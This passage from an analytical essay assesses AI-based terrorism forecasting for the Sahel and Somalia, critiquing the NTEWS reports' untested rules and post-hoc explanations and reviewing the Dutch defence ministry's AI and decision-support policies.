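JNIM has also changed since the data ended. In 2025 it formalised an alliance with the Azawad Liberation Front. On 25 April 2026 the two groups launched an offensive across Mali, taking the town of Kidal and killing the defence minister, according to Small Wars Journal's *JNIM's Mali Offensive and the Limits of Counterterrorism in the Sahel* (2026). The rules available to an officer who read the article in June therefore predated the alliance.

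### Forecasts by subscription

The article refers readers to the Northwestern Terror Early Warning System (NTEWS) for current forecasts. Northwestern University in the United States developed the system with the authors, and it covers six groups, including JNIM. Eight machine learning models estimate how likely a group is to carry out a given type of attack within one to six months, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Northwestern Security and AI Lab Releases New Terrorism Early Warning System Forecasts* (2024). They do not predict exact dates or specific locations, so a forecast might help a headquarters decide where to direct its intelligence work but would not help a patrol decide which road to avoid.

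*Al-Shabaab Forecast Report* (2025), on the Somali group, shows how the system works in practice. Machine learning models make the forecasts, and temporal probabilistic rules then explain them. Because the explanations come from a different method, they may not reflect why the models made a given forecast, which weakens the appeal to explainability.

The report gives a probability for each rule, from 0.68 to 0.92, but no record of how often earlier forecasts came true. It also offers a "historical example validating this rule" for each one, but all of these examples fall within the period of the data, so they can only illustrate the rules, not test them. The example for the forecast that Al-Shabaab will commit atrocities does not illustrate its rule either, because it is a clash between government forces and militants in which no one reported casualties.

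All six explanations include a government raid on the group's facilities. A commander could conclude that raids provoke attacks and should stop, or that raids and attacks both increase when fighting intensifies. The report does not help the commander decide between these conclusions.

### The cost of not using AI

Lindelauf and Herwin Meerveld, of the academy's data science centre, spoke about counterterrorism at the Northwestern lab's conference in October 2024. A year earlier, they and two co-authors had argued in *The Irresponsibility of Not Using AI in the Military* that an ethical judgement must also weigh the consequences of not using AI. They have a point, because people can die when a staff misses a warning among thousands of reports, and critics who count only AI's mistakes overlook these deaths.

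But the argument needs a comparison between people with the software and people without it, and nobody has published one for the JNIM model in the journal. Without that comparison, a ministry cannot tell whether not using the model would lead to more deaths or only spare its analysts some false leads. Using the model also takes up analysts' time and creates a risk that a commander will trust its percentages too much.

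The Ministerie van Defensie had by then chosen to use more AI. Its data science and AI strategy for 2023 to 2027 grouped decision support with intelligence, the field to which the JNIM model belongs. The strategy's plans concern the foundations: organisation-wide data governance, better information technology, investment in knowledge and a data-driven way of working. In a later digital strategy, the ministry made "data, AI and autonomy" a main theme and called for more speed, whereas Van Fenema and co-authors had advised small steps. In 2026 the ministry also adopted a policy on decision support systems, software that offers forecasts or options while a person decides.

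The clearest link between these policies and the authors is that Lindelauf heads the ministry's data science centre. The June 2026 article came too late to influence the 2023 strategy, although its authors may have discussed the same ideas with colleagues for years. It would be stronger evidence of influence if the decision support policy required suppliers to report how their forecasts performed on new data, or required that analysts be able to read the rules behind those forecasts.
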